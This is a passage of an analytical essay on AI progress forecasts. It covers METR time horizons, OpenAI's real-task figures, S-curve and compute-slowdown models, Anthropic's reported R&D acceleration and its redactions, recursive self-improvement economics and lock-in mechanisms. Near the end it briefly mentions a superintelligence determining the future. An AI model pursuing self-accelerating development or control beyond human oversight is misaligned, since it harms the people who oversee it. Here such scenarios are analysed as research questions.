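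These percentages are estimates, not results from a controlled test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the human times are estimates too, and that OpenAI changed its method for the comparison between March and October. When OpenAI published its first set of figures in September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successes on the longest tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and The Rundown AI reported that the charts left out uncertain outcomes. The September and November figures therefore shouldn't be treated as a single trend.

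### Are the famous charts wrong?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares his 16-minute estimate of the 80% horizon at OpenAI with an estimate of about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The ECI conversion gives a horizon 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam concludes that METR's chart and those derived from it may be right about benchmarks but are wrong about real work, and that the gap is widening. Other sceptics have also used this argument. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses it to answer a critic who had cited METR's trend and the ECI as evidence for very short timelines.

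Naam's 16 minutes already includes an upward adjustment. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and sometimes the agents' tools break, so he raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for failures that weren't the AI's fault. One can check roughly how much this matters by applying METR's formula to the two published groups of tasks. On a logarithmic scale, their midpoints are 2.83 and 5.66 hours. October's success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to odds of 0.852 and 0.538, so

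β = log₂(0.852 / 0.538) ≈ 0.66

50% horizon = 2.83 × 0.852^(1/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

80% horizon = 2.2 × (1/4)^(1/0.66) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes

This calculation gives about 16 minutes without any adjustment, so a figure of that size doesn't depend on Naam's correction. Even with a bigger correction, the horizon would be far shorter than the nine hours or so that the ECI conversion implies. If one task in five were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and about 44%, and the 80% horizon would rise to 44 minutes, about a twelfth of the ECI figure.

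The 80% horizon is fragile for a different reason. Both groups of tasks have success rates below 50%, so the calculation has to extrapolate to tasks much shorter than two hours. If the 35% success rate were 33%, the result would be 24 minutes, and if it were 37%, about 10 minutes. A fit that included shorter tasks would be more stable. The ECI conversion is also indirect, because it relies on a rule of thumb drawn from earlier models.

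A 50% horizon is safer to calculate because it lies within the range of the data. OpenAI's 2.2 hours is about one-eighteenth of the roughly 40 hours that recent models reach on METR's tasks. That gap is still large, equal to about four doublings, or 15 months of progress at METR's latest rate.

### Slow growth or fast growth?

Running the same calculation for March shows how the horizons changed in seven months:

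| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon's doubling time was somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 months but shorter than its original seven. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The 50% horizon grew faster because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so their success rate now falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's own suite.

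These data therefore support Naam's claim that AI's ability to do work nobody has to check is growing more slowly than the famous charts suggest. His stronger claim, that AI is improving much more slowly in the real world, holds only at the 80% threshold. Even there the evidence is thin, because changing October's figure from 35% to 33% cuts the 80% doubling time from 19 months to under eight. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't settle the question.

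The choice has a large effect on dates. If AI's task length starts at 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubles every five months, it would reach a work-year of 2,000 hours in late 2030, compared with May 2028 on METR's latest trend. With the 80% figures in the table, the date would be 2046, but replacing 35% with 33% in that calculation would bring it forward to 2034. A date that moves 12 years for two percentage points is too sensitive to take seriously, but the shift from 2028 to 2030 is a reasonable first guess at how much messier work would delay the forecast date.

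### Whose hours, and which tasks?

Part of the gap may come from comparing different people's hours. A specialist at OpenAI who already knows the code may do a job far faster than METR's testers, who are new to it, and Naam accepts that the difference could be up to tenfold. METR's original research found that, on a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

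If one hour of an OpenAI researcher's work equals ten hours for METR's testers, the gaps of 33 and 41 shrink to about three and four, and the gap of 18 in the 50% calculation shrinks to less than two. A job of 2,000 tester-hours would then take an OpenAI researcher 200 hours, which brings the date forward from late 2030 to the middle of 2029. But ten is the top of Naam's range, and the ratio should be smaller for new work that nobody at the company knows well. A steady difference in human speed also changes only the level of the horizon, so it can't explain why the 80% horizon grew so slowly.

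The success rate of OpenAI's agents could be skewed by which tasks its researchers choose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices could account for some of the improvement, which would make growth look too fast. It is just as plausible that growth looks too slow, since people who come to trust an agent tend to give it harder and vaguer jobs, and its success rate then rises less than its ability. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks. To separate the effect of task choice from that of ability, OpenAI would have to keep a fixed sample of real tasks from March and run each new model on it.

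Success rates measured without human help also leave out much of agents' value. An agent that fails more than half of its four-hour tasks can still be very useful to someone who notices the failures quickly. Infobae reports that in an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the company's newest model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. In another survey, of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The respondents were answering hypothetical questions, however, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

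Finding AI's mistakes is becoming a large part of the work. TechRadar reports that tasks OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction. In October, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematics is one of the easier fields to check. In research with less definite answers, a similar error could go unnoticed for months and mislead later work that relies on it.

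Companies can also change the work to suit the AI. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that jobs have their current shape because people do them, and that employers will have strong incentives to make them less messy and easier to divide. A firm might write fuller instructions, add automatic tests, or rearrange a process so that AI handles a long run of steps it does reliably. AI could then replace much of the old job without first mastering it. The gain would come later than the benchmark result, though, because someone has to redesign the work first, and many of the people who understand it well enough are busy with the work itself.

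## Will the trends continue, speed up or flatten?

A forecast based on an accurate measurement of today's AI will still give the wrong date if the growth rate changes. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 depend on AI improving at about its recent pace for another year or two, and the forecasts for the 2030s depend on that pace continuing for much longer.

### Has the curve already turned?

New technologies often improve along an S-shaped curve, and the early part of such a curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data supported levelling off about as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 models that had led the field when they came out, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

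h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, γ is the ceiling, σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula, and the two δs determine how steep the curve is and when it turns. The estimated turning point, after which each month adds less than the one before, is 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a curve of this kind but found a turning point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues don't give the ceiling, but one can estimate it because the curve is at exactly half its ceiling at the turning point. That point falls between the releases of o3, which had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, which had a horizon of 138 minutes. Doubling those figures gives a ceiling of about three to four and a half hours.

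Later models soon passed the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the sample, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, although its interval included much lower values. In the month the paper appeared, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and even the lower end of that interval, about five hours, was above the ceiling. The 40 hours that METR measured in November 2026 is roughly ten times the ceiling, a gap too large to be explained by problems with a few tasks.

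### Why minutes and logarithms give different answers

The early turning point came partly from the way Ge and colleagues measured errors. They chose the curve that minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Errors on old models hardly count when measured in minutes, because those models' horizons are so short. A curve that gives GPT-4 twice its measured horizon of 5.4 minutes is off by 5.4 minutes, or 29 when squared. A curve that is only 10% off for GPT-5 misses by 14 minutes, or about 190 when squared, so the much smaller relative error counts more than six times as much.

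The resulting curve can miss most of the history. Suppose the ceiling is 200 minutes and the curve passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025. Extended back to March 2023, the curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds. That is too low by a factor of 50, but the difference is only about five minutes, so it adds little to the total error.

Fitting in minutes gives the most weight to the newest models, which is reasonable when looking for the first signs of a slowdown. But it made the conclusion depend largely on five models from 2025, and the next two releases overturned it. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, since METR's curve wasn't fitted to minimise errors in minutes. They also tested every curve on the same models they had used to fit it.

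Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids that last problem by comparing how well several curves predict results that weren't used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of the four capability measures it examined.

### One breakthrough after another

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is more interesting because it gives a reason for the growth:

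horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from training larger networks on more data, and reasoning ability comes from the later training that produces reasoning models. Each follows its own S-curve, with a fitted turning point of November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Total ability is the product of the two, so its growth can look exponential for years as gains from a new technology replace those from an old one.

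This model stays close to METR's original trend until early July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour gives about five hours by that date. Reasoning ability can at most double after its turning point, so if base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the horizon should stay below about ten hours. METR's 40 hours is also well above that, though some of the difference may come from the new tasks and statistical method.

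Both fitted curves have failed, but the argument behind the second has not. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one turns, then levels off. On this view, extending METR's line assumes that something as useful as reasoning will come along each time the previous source of progress weakens. That has happened so far, but the time-horizon data can't show whether it will continue. Ge and colleagues say explicitly that they wanted to expose how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make their own.

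### What happens if compute slows

A forecaster can do better than guess about breakthroughs by looking at what pays for them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the time horizon to two uses of compute. Training compute makes a particular model, while experimental compute lets researchers try out ideas for better algorithms. Their argument has three steps:

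1. The horizon's growth rate equals s × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency), where s is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.
2. Algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
3. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows at s × (1 + λ/β) times that rate.

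The time horizon's growth rate is a constant multiple of compute's growth rate, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. The data are most complete for OpenAI, whose compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which puts the multiple close to one.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that each include small and large versions trained in nearly the same way. If algorithms are held fixed, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A fit with the same slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how much data each model had seen. The line bent down slightly at the top, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

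They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer at higher reliability because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

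A slowdown matters less if AI is already further along. Suppose the growth rate halves at the start of 2028. If AI can do 40-hour tasks in September 2026 and that length doubles every 3.6 months until then, AI would reach a work-year of 2,000 hours in September 2028, only four months later than without the slowdown. But if it starts from the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's records of real research tasks, and the length doubles every five months until the slowdown, it would get there in September 2033 instead of late 2030. People who think benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness therefore have a second reason to expect later dates, because more of the remaining progress would have to happen after compute growth slows.

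Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research make progress faster and faster without more chips. They say their forecast holds only until one begins.

### Temporary boosts and rising bills

Compute could also contribute less to progress even if the total keeps growing. Reinforcement learning started out as a small share of the compute used to train a model. If its share is 1%, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once its share reaches half, a tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. Developers can shift compute into this more productive kind of training only until it dominates the total, and after that it can grow no faster than the total does. This is why *METR Time Horizons* expected a return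 to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

Todd similarly suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Claude Mythos Preview may have benefited from a jump in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating. Such a jump permanently raises capabilities but doesn't make later progress faster. So far, though, new boosts have kept arriving.

Running the model also costs money. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that this cost is rising for agents, and charts of time horizons leave it out. A person would cost $6,000 for a 40-hour task at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for human researchers in its NanoGPT experiment. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two runs on average for each success, so each run must cost less than $3,000 to be cheaper than the person, even if spotting the failures is free. For a 2,000-hour task, the limit is $150,000 per run.

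The affordable budget therefore rises with the length of the task. Cost will slow the trend only if the price of a run rises faster than the cost of the human time it replaces, or if extra spending stops producing extra success. METR's expenditure horizons give some evidence of the second problem, since none exceeded $3,300 on the NanoGPT speedrun. That is only one contest, but it suggests that the longest task a model can complete and the longest task worth running it on could grow at different rates.

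### Why 2030 keeps coming up

The growth in spending can't last. By Alexander's figures, the physical compute in the largest training runs has been growing 3.6-fold a year. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, it falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so spending must grow about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, Cotra's $1 billion run in 2025 would grow to roughly $150 billion in 2030 and $400 billion in 2031, which exceeds her ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output, about $300 billion today. Part of the past growth in compute came from longer training runs, so spending would reach the ceiling somewhat later, but developers can't keep lengthening runs, because a model that takes years to train is out of date when it is finished.

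Growth in research staff is limited in a similar way. A company with 1,000 researchers that doubles its staff every year needs 32,000 after five years, while its competitors recruit from the same pool and new researchers take years to train. After 2030, compute can keep growing through cheaper chips and general economic growth, and staff can keep growing too, but only more slowly than now. This is why Todd and others expect AI to transform the economy either by about 2030 or much later.

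A simple example shows how a slowdown affects the probabilities. Suppose the additional effective compute needed for transformative AI is equally likely to fall within any of the next twelve orders of magnitude. Effective compute has been growing by about one order of magnitude a year. Suppose that rate continues from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 and then falls to a quarter of its previous level.

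| | Growth slows after 2030 | Growth never slows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival, 2027–2030 | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of arrival, 2031–2036 | 13% | 50% |
| Total over ten years | 46% | 83% |
| Share of that total falling before 2031 | 73% | 40% |

The probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year is about 8 percentage points for each year before 2031 and about 2 for each later year. The slowdown concentrates the probability in the next few years only by lowering it for later ones, so arrival by 2030 is no more likely and arrival within the next ten years is less likely. This is a reason to pay special attention to the late 2020s, but it gives little reason to be confident that transformative AI will arrive then. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the same argument implies a long wait.

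All these percentages depend on spreading the probability evenly, which is only a convenient assumption. The sharp change after 2030 also depends on research still needing people. If AI can do researchers' work, a shortage of trained people no longer matters much, and progress could speed up at about the time spending slows.

### Anthropic's faster year

Until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November 2026, outsiders had little evidence on whether this was happening beyond what AI companies chose to say. The report's central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores for the company's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

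The measurement included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. With these included, thezvi argues, a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview no longer explains the change, as it could if only public models were counted.

METR was confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in training compute. 80,000 Hours reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup, but that METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. It also thought AI mostly helped human researchers rather than doing projects alone.

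Part of the evidence was that progress sped up at about the time Claude could first write code on its own for hours. The Indian Express also reports that staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, which METR itself found hard to interpret.

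METR also looked for anything likely to stop the acceleration within 12 months, such as a shortage of compute, data or ideas for better algorithms, and found nothing significant. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, which was about 100 pages long, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to thezvi, the analysis of various bottlenecks. It also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen. The remaining summary lists internal benchmark scores, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff numbers and about 15 interviews.

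The company said it withheld the details because knowing exactly what was driving the speedup could help other developers go faster. McCandlish made the same argument in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), while accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern is reasonable if the conclusions are right, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, though they can still debate the benchmark curve. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

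Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the level at which it had promised stronger safeguards. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic says in its latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has now crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

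### Was Anthropic catching up?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

Ord also got 1.4, using a different method. According to 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and he allowed for that jump before measuring the slope. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left in. His reply answers the charge that METR misread its data, but it gives sceptics no new evidence to examine.

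The lower figure for all companies together fits the idea that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind can improve faster by copying methods that already work elsewhere, but it slows down once it catches up. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high. As a rough check, the best score on Epoch AI's public index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 14 or 15 in the previous period, so the pace at the public frontier did not come close to doubling.

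There are other explanations for that gap. The public index leaves out unreleased models. Todd also reports a best guess that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top. AI could be speeding up progress in coding and agent tasks more than in mathematics. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the catch-up explanation on public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but 80,000 Hours reports that he ended up convinced by METR. Still, a real acceleration at one company could be much smaller across the whole field, but forecasts of when AI first reaches some ability depend on the leading company.

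### How much was spending?

The economists Imas and Garicano, who put much of the acceleration down to spending and other inputs, need not disagree with METR, which ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. A company can also buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, written three weeks after METR's report, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to separate the two:

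software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company changes nothing else, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But when researchers have twice as many ideas to test, it is worth giving them twice as much compute. That adds another factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, so the rate of progress doubles. Tadepalli concludes that after allowing for this extra compute, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A rough calculation gives a similar answer, because labour contributes 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

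An acceleration that needs matching growth in compute will weaken when spending slows, as Whitfill's model implies. This holds even if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. That motive may justify crediting AI when judging its importance, but it doesn't change the forecast, because the company has to pay for the compute either way.

Under the same formula, very large claims about productivity are compatible with a much smaller acceleration. A 12-fold increase in labour, with no extra compute, would speed up software progress 3.9-fold. Overall progress would speed up less, because it also includes training compute, which METR found had not accelerated. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone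 had more than doubled each researcher's output. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output gives only the 1.46-fold speedup above unless compute grows too.

### Could the acceleration feed itself?

A constant twofold speedup makes forecast dates earlier but leaves the trend exponential. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that METR says models whether this feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The paper distinguishes between what AI can do and how cheaply it can do it.

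Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds on the same distinction. He describes Cunningham and his co-authors as concentrating on how strongly research responds overall, while he derives that response from a model of individual research tasks. This takes more assumptions but lets him use past data. He keeps the number of chips and human researchers fixed and asks whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Two things have to improve:

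- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI does 90% of the tasks almost instantly, the remaining 10% still take as long as people need for them.
- **Efficiency** is how much research AI does per unit of compute. If AI can do every task but each takes a great deal of compute, a fixed number of chips can run only a few artificial researchers.

Neither can replace the other, because research needs all its tasks done. For each, Tadepalli calculates a return, meaning the number of doublings gained when the total amount of research ever done doubles:

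efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

λ is how much progress one gets from extra research effort, which is less than proportional when people duplicate each other's work. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. η is how fast efficiency rises as the technology improves, and μ is how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. σ here measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and he sets it at 0.61. Acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above one.

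He estimates the capability return partly from METR's time horizons, combined with data on how human completion times vary between tasks. The capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the efficiency return is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both central estimates pass, though efficiency only just does. In simulations that vary all the inputs, progress becomes self-sustaining 49% of the time.

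That 49% is not the probability that AI will take off in the real world, because the model counts only the compute that runs artificial researchers. It leaves out whether they would run short of compute for experiments or for training new models. In Whitfill's compute model, compute for experiments is the main constraint, and including it would lower the figure. On the other hand, the 49% assumes a fixed number of chips, and companies are still buying more.

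The efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80% of the simulations. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by how fast efficiency improves, none of the slowest fifth produced self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Faster growth in time horizons would raise the capability return, but that return already looks high enough. Good data on how quickly frontier models are getting cheaper to run would therefore do more to settle the question than even a much better version of METR's chart.

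## What else must be true for the decade to be decisive?

If the trends continue and AI that can do most research arrives in 2027 or 2028, that would establish only the first of the claim's four premises. For the decade to be decisive, such AI must also change the world greatly and soon, the effects must last, and people acting now must be able to alter them.

### A century of research in ten years

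In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. Their argument depends on parity, the point at which AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. They thought parity was likely within two decades and possible within a few years. They based this partly on METR's original seven-month doubling time, from which they projected that AI could automate many month-long tasks within three to six years.

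They then estimate how fast AI's contribution would grow after parity:

1. The cost of running AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year.
2. The computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold a year.
3. Together, these let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, so AI's contribution grows some 600 times as fast.

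This growth hardly changes the world's total research while AI does only a small part of it, but after parity the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

To work out how much research a century of progress takes, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of growth model as Davidson:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- S is total research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant.
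- They set λ, for duplicated work, at 0.75 and β, for ideas getting harder to find, at 2.4.

If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 4% × λ/β, or 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year. Over ten years, that comes to

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620.

Making a century of progress in a decade takes roughly 600 times as much research effort. The paper's conservative scenario assumes that training compute has stopped growing and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Even then, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

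This enormous margin comes from a model that treats thinking as a substitute for everything else that research needs. To allow for scarce equipment and slow experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still easily exceeds. A footnote, based on a suggestion by the economist Philip Trammell, is a bigger problem for their argument. If many experiments have to happen one after another, extra researchers soon have little to do but wait. The footnote models this by assuming that progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to just under 20%, about 13 times as fast, and a 600-fold increase makes it only about six times as fast. They concede that on these assumptions the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, especially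 if ideas also get harder to find. The share of research that has to happen in sequence therefore matters more than another few factors of ten in AI's growth.

Their decade also begins soon after parity, whenever that comes, and they allow for a few years' delay before more research produces more technology. If parity comes in 2028, most of the change could fall within the next ten years or so. If parity comes in 2035, most of the change would come after that period, and the forecast could be right without making the present decade decisive.

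### From test scores to power in the world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the world will change as fast as AI's abilities do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both were transformative. They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, as people learn to use it, but they don't claim the effects will be small.

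In slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides this process into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters try the products, for example by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people adapt what they do to the technology, which here might mean software made for each user. METR's chart and nearly all the benchmarks measure the first stage. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and argues that testing a model can't show whether a product built on it is useful.

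An AI's abilities give it power in the world only when somebody supplies it with equipment, access and permission to act. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months before anyone knew whether it was safe. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

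Both sides accept that institutions are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to slow the change itself, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much of the change to happen anyway, leaving institutions too little time to handle it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could make a century's progress even if medicine stood still, because most of it could come in fields that need few physical experiments, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. This saves the forecast but weakens the second premise, because a century of progress in mathematics would change the world less than a century of progress in everything.

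The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI companies' own research. These companies can use their models the day they build them, so AI development can speed up without any hospital or bank changing anything. The argument is much stronger for physical industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. In one of their examples, fully automated factories take two years to build more factories, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time. The number of factories then doubles every two and a half years and grows about 16-fold in a decade. That growth can start only once robots can replace most manual workers.

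*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. That is correct, since effects that start gradually can still become very unusual. But for this decade to be decisive, the unusual effects must also come soon. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about what AI eventually does and still be right that most of it won't happen before the 2030s.

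### What could become permanent?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important decisions ahead "grand challenges". A development qualifies if the way people handle it could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between extinction and the best possible outcome. This definition doesn't require the effects to be permanent, and the authors say that it also works for someone who cares only about the next few decades. Their long list of challenges, from engineered diseases to AI-generated propaganda, is therefore mainly evidence that a lot would be at stake. The third premise needs mechanisms that would make a decision last, and they describe several:

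- **Loyal forces.** Even a dictator now depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. AI soldiers and officials might never do so.
- **Copied values.** A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never fades.
- **Binding agreements.** Countries could build a treaty into their automated armies, and it might stay in force even if both sides came to regret it.
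- **World government.** If one state or alliance came to govern everyone, no rival state could overthrow it, and its constitution could last a very long time.
- **Claims in space.** Whoever first settled another star system might find it easy to defend, which would make the first division of space very hard to undo.

The first two would protect a regime from its own people but not from a stronger country. For its values to last indefinitely, it would also need to have no serious rivals, or a position that rivals couldn't attack. In one of the paper's historical examples, Russia used its better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and the modern state still benefits from that land. But the tsars who conquered it were replaced by a communist government that is also gone, so Russia's temporary lead secured lasting resources without preserving the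 conquerors' values.

Settling other stars would be the most durable change and the furthest off. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending out ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. That is roughly as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth in a thousand years, so somebody would first have to build an enormous industry in space. But governments could agree this decade on rules for claiming resources in space, or fail to. It is an open question whether such rules would still bind anyone once the resources became valuable.

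### Eventful times and times of unusual leverage

Even if some decisions will be permanent, people may not be able to improve them now. One reason to wait is that superintelligent AI, if it shares human aims, could give much better advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before such AI does, and that some solutions will stop being available. For example, rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to ensure that data centres and chip production are spread across democratic countries, and to start working on the rights of digital minds.

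"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the danger of waiting with a 20th century that runs at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Because people can't think ten times as fast, it is as if technology had developed at its usual pace but everyone had been awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

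If that is right, the best years to prepare may be the ones before parity. Most of the upheaval would come afterward, when people would have the least time to think.

MacAskill had drawn a similar distinction earlier, in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). The paper calls a time influential if resources spent directly on doing good then, instead of being invested for later, can be expected to achieve a great deal. His example is a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the whole human future but no way of knowing it. This person lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because nobody could have used the opportunity on purpose.

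Writers in this debate differ on how much is at stake and how much people can do about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a very eventful decade after parity and argue that preparing now would help, but they don't try to show that an hour or a dollar does more good today than at any other time. Karnofsky made a strong claim about how much was at stake this century and a much weaker one about anyone's ability to help. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the prediction of sudden upheaval. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom come closest to making strong claims about both, since they think whoever controls the first superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, could determine the entire future.

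### Would it be too great a coincidence?

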